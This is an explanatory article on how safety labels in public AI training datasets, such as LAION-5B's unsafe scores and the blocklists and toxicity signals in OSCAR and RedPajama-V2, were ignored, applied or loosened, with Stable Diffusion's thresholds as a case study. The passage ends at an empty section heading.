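# Why safety labels on AI training data often go unused

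## What are safety labels on training data, and what does it mean to leave them unused?

A safety label is a mark or score on a single item of AI training data, such as an image or a web page, that indicates how likely the item is to be harmful, for example pornographic or toxic. Many large public datasets for image and language models carry such labels. Some also come with a safe subset, a version from which the makers have already removed the items labelled harmful. A label has no effect until a developer acts on it, most simply by filtering, which means removing items from the training data because of their label. Developers have often skipped this step. Proposed explanations include fear of losing useful capability, distrust of the labels, doubt that filtering makes a model safer, and the way organisations divide and reward data work.

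### Where labels come into the making of a model

Current AI models learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, explains that when a model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Over a very large dataset, these adjustments build up internal patterns that also work on new material. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of this process, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text.

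Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. Developers train it to follow instructions and refuse requests during post-training, the later stages that shape its behaviour. Safety labels on pretraining data matter earlier, because they can affect what the base model learns from.

Most training data comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new snapshot of web pages about every month. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes RedPajama-V2, an open collection of 113 billion documents in five languages, built from 84 of those snapshots. A person looking at one document per second would need about 3,600 years to see them all, so software has to do the labelling.

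### How a label is made

The tool that takes the least computing is a blocklist, a list of words or web addresses whose presence gets an item labelled or removed. Weber and colleagues use both kinds in RedPajama-V2. For every document that carries labels, they give the number of matches with a public list of obscene words and a flag for whether the document's web domain is on a list known as UT1. Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, based the adult-content label on UT1 in OSCAR 22.01, a large collection of web text in many languages. Schools use UT1 to control internet access, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. Its adult section has roughly 3.7 million entries, which include sites devoted to pornography and sites where users can post it, such as several social networks. A label based on UT1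 therefore depends on where a page is hosted, regardless of what the page contains.

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for toxicity. It learns to predict the judgments of people who have marked a large number of comments as toxic or not. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes this process for the best-known example, Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found 29 that used it to filter pretraining data. Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

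Perspective scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to the human annotators were looser, and a comment needed only to be rude or to be likely to have that effect. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70 percent of readers would object, or that the text is 70 percent as bad as it could be. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a test set in which half the texts were toxic, a very different proportion from that in web text.

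Suppose that 3 percent of the documents in a collection are toxic, and take 0.7 at face value as a probability under the even split. Bayes' rule then puts the chance that a document with this score is toxic at

(0.7 × 0.03) / (0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.97) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percent. The score still ranks texts, but the number at which a developer should start removing them depends on the collection. Length causes trouble too. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of an input, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation left out, while documents in RedPajama-V2 typically run to between 850 and 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone who wants to score a whole page has to cut it up and choose a way to combine the results.

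Images need a different method, usually one based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an item, so that items with similar content get similar lists. OpenAI trained a network called CLIP to do this for both pictures and captions, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" get similar lists. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used CLIP to build LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. To produce the dataset's safety scores, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022, *LAION-5B*) used one version of CLIP to turn each image into 768 numbers and a small classifier to compute from those numbers the probability that the image was unsafe.

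The team collected training examples by searching an older LAION dataset for images whose embeddings lay near certain keywords, and added some from two art collections. This gave about 682,000 images in five categories: neutral, drawing, "porn", "hentai" (pornographic drawings in a Japanese style) and "sexy". Neutral images and drawings counted as safe, and the rest as unsafe. "Unsafe" here therefore covers only sexual content. The team ran a separate classifier for violence, degradation and similar content.

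### From a score to a decision

LAION-5B is a table of links to images, with some information about each image. Developers download the images from the original websites. The row below describes a product photograph. It comes from *laion aesthetic 5.5 HQ*, a selection of about ten million LAION images that a user of the sharing site Hugging Face compiled.

| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
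| URL | an address on a web shop's image server | where to download the picture |
| TEXT | "Bloch Dansoft White Leather Ballet Slippers - S0205G/S0205L" | the caption from the web page |
| WIDTH, HEIGHT | 998, 1514 | size in pixels |
| similarity | 0.359 | how well picture and caption match |
| pwatermark | 0.072 | estimated probability of a watermark |
| punsafe | 0.229 | estimated probability that the picture is unsafe |

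The similarity figure is the cosine of the angle between the picture's embedding *a* and the caption's embedding *b*, or (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖). It would be 1 if the two lists of numbers pointed in exactly the same direction. LAION had already used this column to delete data, dropping English pairs below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates. The slippers pair scored 0.359, so LAION kept it.

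The unsafe score was not used to filter the dataset in this way. To filter by it, someone has to choose a threshold *t* and remove every row with punsafe > *t*. In *LAION-5B*, the blog post that announced the dataset, Beaumont (2022) counts an image as unsafe if its unsafe score is above 0.5 and as watermarked if its watermark score is above 0.8. The slippers would stay at a threshold of 0.5 but be removed at 0.2. A threshold of 0.05 would also remove a pack of men's swim shorts (0.072) and a wedding dress with a lace neckline (0.053), both from the same selection. A news photograph whose caption describes a child being cut with a knife in a religious procession would stay at all of these thresholds. It scores 0.00008 because the classifier detects sexual content and the picture has none.

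Beaumont notes that users may pick other thresholds to change the balance between precision (the share of removed items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are removed). A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. At a threshold of 0.5, Beaumont counted 2.9 percent of the English part of LAION-5B as unsafe, or roughly 67 million of 2.3 billion pairs, and he thought the true proportion might be lower.

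Filtering by the unsafe score takes little work. LAION published the scores both as separate files, which a user has to join to the main table, and in a version that is already joined. With the joined version, a user only has to add one comparison to a line of code that probably already checks image size.

### Why dataset makers tag instead of deleting

The makers could have made that comparison themselves and released only the text that passed, but they mostly chose to leave the rest in and label it. Abadji and colleagues call the labels in OSCAR 22.01 "non-destructive filters", and part of their reasoning is practical. Because a wrong label doesn't delete any text, the makers can run stricter tests than they would trust for deletion, and can use the results to improve the tests.

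Weber and colleagues go further with the same idea. RedPajama-V2 keeps its raw text almost untouched and supplies 46 quality signals for a portion of about 50 trillion tokens. These signals are precomputed measurements such as length, repetition or the count of blocklisted words. Weber and colleagues prefer to let users decide what makes a good dataset. Users can filter the data into stricter datasets, for example by applying the rules of C4, an older and much smaller cleaned web dataset, to the signals to create a dataset of that kind. Someone who starts from C4 can't recover the text its makers removed.

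Another reason to keep offensive images is that researchers can study them and learn to curate such data better, which is partly why Schuhmann and colleagues kept them. Their own classifier, for instance, used 208,000 examples of pornography from LAION's previous dataset. If LAION had purged that dataset completely, the team would have had to find its examples elsewhere.

Illegal material is an exception. LAION tried to delete such images from the start, and it removed links to suspected child sexual abuse images when it later reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B.

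When a dataset's makers tag images as unsafe instead of deleting them, a user who does nothing trains on those images too. Schuhmann and colleagues were aware that a lot depended on the user. They encouraged developers to state in a model card, the short public description that accompanies a model, which subsets and tagged images they had used. They also advised against using the dataset for deployed products, and warned that the tags were too imperfect to produce a truly safe subset. But LAION released the table under a licence that, in Beaumont's words, "poses no particular restriction", so a developer could ignore all of this advice without breaking any rule.

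### Six ways to treat a label

People who argue about unused labels do not always mean the same thing by "unused." We can sort what a developer may do with a label into six cases.

1. *Ignored.* The label is there and the developer trains on the data without consulting it. The selection with the ballet slippers shows how this comes about on a small scale. Its script tests size, watermark score and an aesthetic score. It has no test for the unsafe score, and the unsafe scores in the result run all the way up to 1.

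2. *Measured but not acted on.* The developer works out how much of the data is harmful, perhaps publishes the figure, and trains on all of it regardless. Readers learn something about the data; the model learns from the same data as before.

3. *Applied too loosely to matter.* A filter exists, but its threshold is so high that little is removed. The watermark test in the script just mentioned comes close to this: it drops an image only above 0.95, where Beaumont would already call it watermarked above 0.8.

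4. *Applied as a filter.* The developer removes the labelled items at a threshold that takes out a substantial part of them. When LAION made its own selection of attractive images, for instance, it first kept only rows with an unsafe score below 0.5.

5. *Shown to the model as a condition.* The developer keeps all the data and shows the model each item's label during training, often as a control token, a special symbol in front of the text. Afterwards the developer can request text of the harmless kind. This is conditional pretraining, and it uses the label fully while deleting nothing.

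6. *Not disclosed.* The developer does not report whether or how the label played a part.

Strictly speaking, a label is unused only if the developer ignored it or merely measured it. Filtering with a very loose threshold technically counts as use, but whether it amounts to real filtering is a judgement that requires knowing the number of items removed as well as the threshold. Use also has to be assessed separately for each label and each model. A developer may filter by a web-address list and ignore the toxicity scores in the same dataset. Another may skip the supplied tags and run a better classifier of its own, in which case the tags are unused even though the developer did not neglect the harm.

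Non-disclosure needs the most careful interpretation because it is common and easily mistaken for neglect. Weber and colleagues observe that most reports on leading language models give few or no details about the pretraining data. A report that never mentions filtering is compatible with every other case on the list. Its developer may have filtered heavily and kept quiet for commercial reasons, or may have started from a subset that somebody else had already filtered. For example, a team that trained on LAION's selection of attractive images benefited from the unsafe score even if nobody on the team knew that the column existed. The omission is therefore evidence of poor documentation, but only weak evidence about what went into the model. A statement that the developer filtered for toxicity is also incomplete without the threshold used. Hartmann and colleagues found that users of Perspective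 often failed to report theirs, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the filter removed a substantial amount of data or almost none.

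## What became of the safety tags in public image datasets?

LAION's datasets are the best place to follow an image tag from its maker to a finished model, because the tags were public and several developers published how they chose their training data. ImageNet, a collection of nearly 15 million sorted photographs, is an older precedent. Researchers used it to train and compare image models for most of the 2010s. In 2019 its curators recommended removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories of people, since many of the names were offensive or described something a photograph cannot show. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) write in *Multimodal datasets* that the field largely ignored this recommendation. Google later trained two leading image models, EfficientNetV2 and CoAtNet, on the unfiltered collection, and the organisers of a 2021 contest expressly allowed entrants to do the same.

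### The first tag and the first audit

Most of that paper concerns LAION-400M, a dataset of about 414 million image-caption pairs that LAION released in 2021 as an open substitute for the private collection OpenAI had used to train CLIP. LAION used CLIP to tag each pair "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" or "NSFW" ("not safe for work", which mostly means nudity and pornography). It described the tags as conservative, with more false alarms than misses. In its announcement, it put the share of NSFW pictures below 1 percent.

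Birhane and colleagues first tried ordinary words on the search page that LAION had published with the dataset. Words such as "aunty", "nun" and "big" returned pornography, and some of the images depicted rape. The search software could have ranked such images misleadingly high, so the team turned to the metadata. They took every image-text pair whose caption contained a given word and counted how many also had one of seven terms, among them "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot", in the caption or the web address. Then they looked up LAION's safety tags for the matching pairs.

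| Word in caption | Pairs | Pairs that also match a listed term | Of these, tagged NSFW | Tagged UNSURE | Tagged UNLIKELY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 | 164 | 2,291 | 9,327 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 918 | 5,724 | 4,013 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 273 | 863 | 1,623 |

LAION had tagged 1.4 percent of the matching "Desi" pairs as NSFW and 79 percent as unlikely to be. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the tag was an unreliable filter. The figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the matching pictures may be harmless. The team describes a simple string match, which would find "hot" in "photo" and "hotel", and a nun's costume in an adult size would match on "adult". The pornography found in the searches is firmer evidence that LAION-400M held a good deal of it, but it doesn't give an error rate for the tag. Another weakness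 is that more than half of the matching "Latina" pairs are tagged "UNSURE", which doesn't tell a developer whether to keep them.

The audit also found fault with the one content filter that LAION had applied to every pair, which measured the similarity between picture and caption. LAION-400M kept pairs that scored at least 0.3. A portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins scored 0.28 with a caption calling it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag, but 0.31 with a caption about a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. The filter would have removed the first pair and kept the second.

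### A better score, and LAION's own models

Schuhmann and colleagues credit this audit and similar work for the improved tagging in LAION-5B, which followed in 2022. Developers now had a score between 0 and 1 instead of a vague "UNSURE" tag. The team's classifier flagged about 3 percent of the 5.85 billion pairs, about 175 million images, as sexual content.

The paper could leave readers with two rather different impressions of how far to trust the new score. In the datasheet, a set of standard questions and answers about the dataset, Schuhmann and colleagues repeat their warning against using it in deployed products, calling such use "neither safe nor responsible", and restrict the dataset to research. In an appendix, they write that the tags filter out almost all the unsafe results in their search page, and that this gives confidence that a generative model trained on the data won't produce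 unexpectedly unsafe images. That assurance can only hold if the model's developer applies the tags.

LAION does not seem to have used the safety tags to filter the training data for its own main models. To show that open data could match OpenAI's, it trained a series of CLIP models on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues describe the training in detail but mention no filter on the unsafe score. In the *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/16*, which covers a later model in the series, LAION lists the training data as the English subset of two billion samples and warns that the dataset is uncurated. It says the tags can be used to extract a "safe" subset, but doesn't claim to have done so, and under "Training Procedure" it wrote only "TODO". LAION has therefore not disclosed whether it filtered the data, but the warning would be odd if it had trained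 on the safe subset.

LAION did use a tag on a smaller project. OpenAI had released its image generator GLIDE only in a version trained without pictures of people, and LAION trained it further to add them back. For one version it used roughly 25 million pairs from LAION-2B-en, after removing those tagged "NSFW" or "LIKELY" and those with certain slurs in their captions. LAION therefore had working code for filtering by tag. It may have treated GLIDE and CLIP differently because GLIDE makes pictures that users will see, whereas CLIP makes none. But Schuhmann and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and the best-known image generator trained on their data began its training without the filter.

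### Stable Diffusion 1

Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, led work on the first version, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* names Robin Rombach of Stability AI and Patrick Esser of Runway as the team's leaders. To train such a model, developers add random noise to a compressed copy of a picture and have a network predict the noise, with the caption as a guide. The finished model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. What it can draw depends heavily on the pictures and captions in its training data.

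According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, training started with the whole English part of LAION-5B. The first stage took 237,000 steps, each an adjustment of the network after a batch of 2,048 images, for a total of about 485 million image views. Unless CompVis applied a filter that the card doesn't mention, roughly 14 million of those views (2.9 percent, by LAION's count for the English pairs) were of images that LAION would have called unsafe.

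The team added filters later, for version 1.2, after a second stage of training on 170 million high-resolution pictures. It kept pictures that were originally at least 512 by 512 pixels, with an aesthetics score (a prediction of how much people would like the picture) above 5 and a watermark probability below 0.5. CompVis notes that the watermark estimate came from the LAION-5B metadata. That metadata also includes the unsafe score, but CompVis doesn't mention filtering on it at any stage.

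It is hard to believe that nobody on the project knew of the score. Someone had to open the metadata to use the watermark column, and Schuhmann and colleagues list their co-author Katherine Crowson as a contributor to Stable Diffusion's development. Stability AI had also helped to pay for LAION-5B. The last stage is less certain. Version 1.4 continued training on a list called "laion-aesthetics v2 5+", and the card does not give the list's full rules. LAION had applied a cutoff of 0.5 on the unsafe score to at least one of its selections of attractive pictures, so this list may have inherited a similar cutoff, though that would not change the first stage.

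CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* acknowledges that the training data contains adult material and calls the model unfit for products "without additional safety mechanisms". The main mechanism was a checker for finished images. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, which proposed text for the version 1.4 card, says the checker compares the model's outputs with a fixed list of NSFW concepts that the developers deliberately keep hidden. The checker is separate software that can block a picture after the model has made it, but it doesn't change what the model has learned, and anyone who runs the model without it gets unchecked pictures.

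There is some evidence that the dataset's contents showed up in the model's output. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) retrieved the 100 images in LAION-2B-en closest to the phrase "Japanese body", and did the same for other countries. On average, 22 percent of the images showed nudity, but the figure for Japan was over 90 percent, and three other Asian countries were also in the top five. Stable Diffusion's images followed the same ethnic pattern. A search for bodies will find more nudity than a random sample would, so the 22 percent is not an estimate for the whole dataset. But the differences between countries suggest that the model learned an association from its training data.

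### Version 2 and the threshold of 0.1

Rombach also led the work on version 2, which Stability AI released in November 2022. This time the team used the unsafe score to filter the training data. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives a threshold of 0.1, which the developers call conservative, and a minimum aesthetics score of 4.5. The team trained the model from scratch, so it inherited nothing from version 1's unfiltered stage, and kept the filter on for all 1.4 million steps of the base model's training.

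A threshold of 0.1 is strict. It also removed from version 2 every picture scored between 0.1 and LAION's cut-off of 0.5, all of which the classifier rated as more likely safe than not. In the earlier example, it would remove the white ballet slippers, which scored 0.229, but keep the swim shorts and the wedding dress.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, defended the filter as a way to protect children. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote to users, in a message reported in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He worried that a model that had learned to draw both children and pornography could combine them. A company that has given its model away can't stop users from asking for such images, so he chose to remove the pornography rather than the images of children.

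Some users accused the company of censorship and restricting artistic freedom. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without such limits. Users also complained that they could no longer get pictures of celebrities or in the style of named artists, but this was due to version 2's new text encoder, the part that turns a user's request into numbers. Mostaque explained that the training data for the version 1 encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, had included many celebrities and artists, while the data for LAION's replacement had not. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, likewise traces the loss of NSFW pictures to the cleaned training data and the other losses to the encoder. Because both changes came in one release, general complaints about version 2 are poor evidence of the filter's effect.

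Mostaque also told critics that they could fine-tune the model on NSFW pictures themselves, and that it is much easier to add material to a model than to remove it. The filter therefore shaped the model Stability AI published, but not necessarily the versions people later made from it. In 2026, researchers ran a controlled experiment to test how much such a filter changes the published model itself.

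### Version 2.1 and the threshold of 0.98

One complaint did stem from the tag. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reported that version 2 had become better at architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. This is plausible, since the classifier was trained to treat "sexy" pictures as unsafe, and a harmless photograph of someone in a swimsuit could easily score above 0.1.

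Stability AI responded within weeks by loosening the filter. The developers trained version 2 for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold of 0.1, then for 155,000 steps at 0.98, according to the new model's entry in Microsoft's online catalogue (*stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*), which lists Stability AI as author and publisher.

A threshold of 0.98 removes only the pictures that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 brought back the swimsuits and portraits that Stability AI wanted, but also every picture scoring between 0.5 and 0.98, all of them unsafe by LAION's own cut-off.

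| Rule | Ballet slippers (score 0.229) | A picture with a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1, first stage: no filter stated | stay | stays |
| LAION's own cut-off: 0.5 | stay | goes |
| Stable Diffusion 2: 0.1 | go | goes |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, final stage: 0.98 | stay | stays |

Stability AI maintained that the looser filter "still stripped out adult content" and only reduced the false positives. This could be largely true if the classifier gives most pornography a score above 0.98. Judging the claim would require knowing how many pictures the looser filter let back in and what they show, and Stability AI published neither. It also didn't explain why it chose a threshold so close to the top of the scale rather than a value such as 0.5. Counting the steps behind version 2, the strict filter was in force for about 92 percent of the 1.9 million steps that led to version 2.1,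 so the looser threshold alone understates how much filtering went into the model.

A reader looking up the threshold can easily find the wrong one. The catalogue entry opens with both values, but its "Training Data" paragraph gives only 0.1 and still describes it as conservative. The same paragraph was also in the model's Hugging Face repository, where someone proposed deleting it.

Safety labels can go unused by choice as well as through neglect. Stability AI applied the tag, found that it removed too many useful pictures, and all but switched it off for the last part of training. The company had to weigh keeping out sexual content against drawing people well, and it favored the latter after complaints from users, who noticed the poorer pictures of people but not the sexual content that had been kept out.

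### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

A year later, attention moved from legal pornography to illegal images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online services, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel reported 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the links in LAION-5B, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered the figure an undercount. LAION took both LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline.

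Stability AI replied that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B. This is relevant to version 2, because the developers had removed everything with an unsafe score above 0.1. It is much less relevant to version 1, whose first training stage used the whole English part of the dataset. The filters that CompVis describes for later stages selected images by size, visual appeal and watermarks. Stability AI also distinguishes between the versions in *Stable Safety*, a page of safety commitments, where one commitment covers only versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI" and so excludes version 1.

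In August 2024 LAION reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse material. LAION published two versions, and the one labelled "safe" also leaves out most of the pictures that its classifier had rated as sexual.

The tags would probably have kept many of the abuse images out of a model if the developer had used a low threshold, because an explicit picture of abuse is likely to get a high score for its sexual content. A threshold of 0.98 would have let more through than one of 0.1. But the score doesn't indicate the person's age or whether the picture is legal, so nobody could have used it to tell these few thousand images from the roughly 175 million that LAION had flagged as sexual. It would also miss pictures of abused children that are not explicit. LAION had tried to delete illegal images with CLIP before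 the first release but had missed these few thousand. Comparing images with lists of known abuse material is far more precise, though it can't find a picture that nobody has reported yet.

It also matters when developers apply the filter. Those who filter LAION's table of links before downloading never download the removed pictures, but those who download everything and filter just before training may keep the illegal files on disk, even if the model is never trained on them. Only LAION could remove the links from the public table, whatever filters its users applied.

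The tag also could not detect harmful captions. Birhane and colleagues had found harmless pictures in LAION-400M with pornographic or abusive captions. LAION computes its score from the picture alone, so it does not flag these pairs, but an image generator learns from the caption too. For *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), Birhane and others ran a model that detects hateful text on samples of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12 million from LAION-2B-en. Hateful captions were more common in LAION-2B-en, the larger dataset, so its better image tags had evidently not made the captions safer.

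### Filtering before release

Other dataset makers filtered the data themselves. Birhane and colleagues point to Conceptual Captions, an earlier dataset from Google, whose makers included pornography and profanity detectors in a set of image filters that discarded more than 65 percent of the candidates. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues did the same with CommonPool, a newer and much larger collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, which they introduced in *DataComp* (2023), a contest for methods of selecting training data. Before release, they removed images that a classifier similar to LAION's rated as unsafe and captions that a toxicity classifier flagged. CommonPool is therefore filtered by default, unlike LAION-5B. Its makers, not each user, are responsible for choosing the threshold, and a user who finds the filter too strict, as Stability AI did, can't loosen it.

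For faces, CommonPool relies on something closer to a label. The metadata gives the position of each detected face, and the standard download tool uses these positions to blur the faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the collection, covers identity documents and résumés among the images, personal details in the captions, and problems with the face positions and with the data that cameras store inside image files. Filtering before release protects careless users only from the harms that the makers thought of. Filters for sexual and toxic content, for example, would not catch a scanned passport.

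The LAION datasets remain in use. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the people in the entire dataset, whereas earlier audits had mostly looked at samples or captions, and uses the labels to study how bias passes from data to models. Some recent developers do apply the old unsafe score. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) studies image generators that need only a few steps to make a picture. The researchers trained on LAION-Pop, a small selection from LAION-5B, and kept images with scores below 0.2. They call this threshold conservative and report that over 90 percent of the images fall below it. They had to choose it themselves because developers of image generators usually disclose little about their training data. Four years after LAION published the score, its users still had no common threshold. LAION's cut-off was 0.5, Stability AI had called 0.1 conservative, and Stable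 Diffusion 2.1 ended at 0.98.

*MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image generators, used several safety filters rather than relying on a single score. The team merged LAION-2B-en with other sources and kept only the LAION images that also appear in the safe version of Re-LAION, which removed 1.29 million. They then ran two public detectors and one of their own over the merged pool and dropped every image that any of the three flagged, another 1.19 million. Some of these came from the other sources, so the number doesn't measure what LAION's classifier had missed. As a last check, the team searched the remaining data for the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known NSFW images, looked at them by eye, and found nothing more to remove. Together, the safety filters removed 2.1 percent of the pool and left 118.6 million images.

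## What became of the toxicity and adult-content labels in public text corpora?

LAION published its safety scores and let each developer decide whether to use them. The makers of text corpora, the large collections of writing that developers use to pretrain language models, more often made that decision themselves before release. Their choices have also affected later corpora, because developers often build a new corpus partly from older ones and inherit the older ones' filtering.

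### C4 and the corpora that copied it

C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is an English web corpus of about 175 billion tokens that Google researchers extracted from Common Crawl to train their language model T5. They discarded every page that contained even one entry from a public list of obscene words, the same list that RedPajama-V2 later used for its word counts. Such a rule can discard harmless pages. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) report that they often came across the word "bitch" in one collection of historical newspapers, and that it always referred to a female dog or another animal. Jesse Dodge and others later audited what C4's filter had removed.

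C4 also exists in a version without the word filter, but "C4" usually refers to the filtered version. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) compares C4 with other web corpora and lists the word blocklist as a fixed part of C4's processing. Weber and colleagues copied the standard English version, "c4_en", into RedPajama-V1, their attempt to rebuild the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model from Meta's short description. They published a table of the points that the description left unclear, such as which Common Crawl snapshots Meta had used, but the table doesn't include the choice between versions of C4.

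As Weber and colleagues explain it, Meta included C4 because it wanted a second, differently processed version of Common Crawl alongside its own, so safety does not seem to have been the reason. In RedPajama-V1, the 175 billion tokens from C4 had gone through the word filter. Another 878 billion tokens, nearly three quarters of the corpus, came directly from Common Crawl. The RedPajama team selected those pages for their resemblance to Wikipedia and to the pages that Wikipedia cites, and they describe no test for obscene words in this part. A page that C4's makers had removed for a single word could therefore come back in through the larger part if a later crawl picked it up again. Neither part carries a toxicity label, so a developer who noticed the difference would have to run their own blocklist or classifier.

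Later corpora inherited this mixture. SlimPajama is a cleaned and deduplicated version of RedPajama-V1, and Zyda drew on SlimPajama in turn. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) also added C4 to their corpus, *Dolma*, following what they understood to be the recipe for LLaMA and Llama 2. The team behind ROOTS, the corpus used to train the multilingual model BLOOM, applied a milder word rule. According to Arnett and colleagues, they removed texts with a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam, so a single match was not enough to remove a page.

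The research group EleutherAI ran a profanity checker on The Pile, which it released in 2020, but probably used it only to measure profanity, not to remove it. Penedo and colleagues' overview of how the common corpora were made lists a filter for obscene words for C4 and an optional adult blocklist for OSCAR 22.01. The only content filter it lists for The Pile is a classifier that picks out web pages resembling curated text. Only 18 percent of The Pile's roughly 340 billion tokens come from the web, and the rest come from sources such as books, scientific papers and computer code. If the profane passages were left in, the developers who trained GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia and other models on The Pile trained them on those passages too, unless they added a filter themselves.

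### Labels left to the user

OSCAR 22.01 and RedPajama-V2 come closest to LAION's approach. Abadji and colleagues built OSCAR 22.01 from a Common Crawl snapshot of November and December 2021. They used the UT1 blocklist to label adult content, and they also labeled documents with faults such as very few lines or an unusual number of non-letter characters.

The adult label is rare. In the French part of OSCAR, it applies to 32,870 of 52,037,098 documents, or 0.06 percent. Removing them all would lose very little data, so a better reason for ignoring the label is that it finds so little adult content. Auditors had found a larger proportion in an earlier version of OSCAR, and Abadji and colleagues take this as a hint that the blocklist performs badly. They recommend using a model for the adult label in future.

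They also checked the first 100 flagged French documents by hand. They judged 77 to be sexually explicit, though these included good-quality educational texts. Two of the remaining 23 came from LGBTQI+ websites. Most of the other errors came from sites that did not belong on the list, perhaps because their addresses had once hosted something else. One LGBTQI+ site, tetu.com, accounted for 1,063 flagged documents, or 3.2 percent of all the French documents with the adult label. A developer who applied the label would have removed little pornography, along with a noticeable amount of ordinary writing for gay readers.

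The low count may be partly due to an earlier filter as well as the list. Penedo and colleagues tried a blocklist from the same source on 832 million Common Crawl pages, and 0.73 percent matched, more than eleven times the share in French OSCAR. Some of those matches were mistakes, and their version of the list covered a few categories besides pornography. But before applying any labels, Abadji and colleagues had also dropped documents made up mainly of short lines, which may have removed some pornography because many picture and video sites have little other text.

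To compare corpora, Penedo and colleagues trained models of one and three billion parameters on OSCAR 22.01 and several others. They call OSCAR's adult blocklist optional and don't report whether they used it, although they do report skipping another optional step, the removal of duplicate lines. So few documents were flagged that using the blocklist would probably not have changed their results.

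RedPajama-V2 offers more labels over a much larger body of text. Together AI's announcement of the dataset, *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023), puts the obscene-word count and the web-address signal in the category "Sensitive / toxic content". The web-address signal also records which UT1 category a domain belongs to. Weber and colleagues computed the signals only for the 32.8 billion documents whose wording is closer to Wikipedia's. The other 80.5 billion, 71 percent of the total, have no safety label. The team plotted the distributions of the other kinds of signal but not those of the two safety signals, so a user can't tell from the paper how much text a filter on them would remove.

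Using the signals takes only a few lines of code, and Together AI published examples. One applies C4's rules and rejects any page that contains an obscene word. Another applies RedPajama-V1's rules and tests only how closely a page resembles those that Wikipedia cites. A developer who copies one of these functions will use or ignore the obscene-word count depending on which older corpus they want to imitate, and they may well choose for reasons of text quality. Together AI presents RedPajama-V2 as lifting a burden off the community, whereas Soldaini and colleagues describe it as "placing the onus on model developers" to decide on their own filtering.

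To help with such decisions, Weber and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2 in different ways and trained a small model on each version. Most of the models had 468 million parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, and a few had 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 350 billion. The filters were C4's rules, rules from DeepMind's Gopher model that select natural and unrepetitive text, and several methods that favour text resembling Wikipedia or books. No experiment tested the word count or the web-address signal on its own. The benchmarks covered abilities such as completing sentences and answering science questions, and none measured how toxic a model's output was.

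Two of the runs come close to testing the word rule. Both used the same nine snapshots, the same rules for natural language and the same classifier, but one applied C4's full rules and the other only its rules for single lines, such as dropping lines without closing punctuation. In Together AI's sample code, the obscene-word rule applies to whole pages, so the first run may have included it and the second would not have. The average benchmark scores were almost the same, at 36.7 with the full rules and 36.4 with the line rules. But the model trained under the full rules was clearly worse at predicting text from The Pile, with a perplexity of 41.8 against 32.4 (lower is better). This gap can't be attributed to the word rule, because Weber and colleagues don't say whether their C4 filter included it. C4's page rules also penalise curly brackets, which are common in computer code, and The Pile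 contains a lot of code.

### A model trained with somebody else's labels

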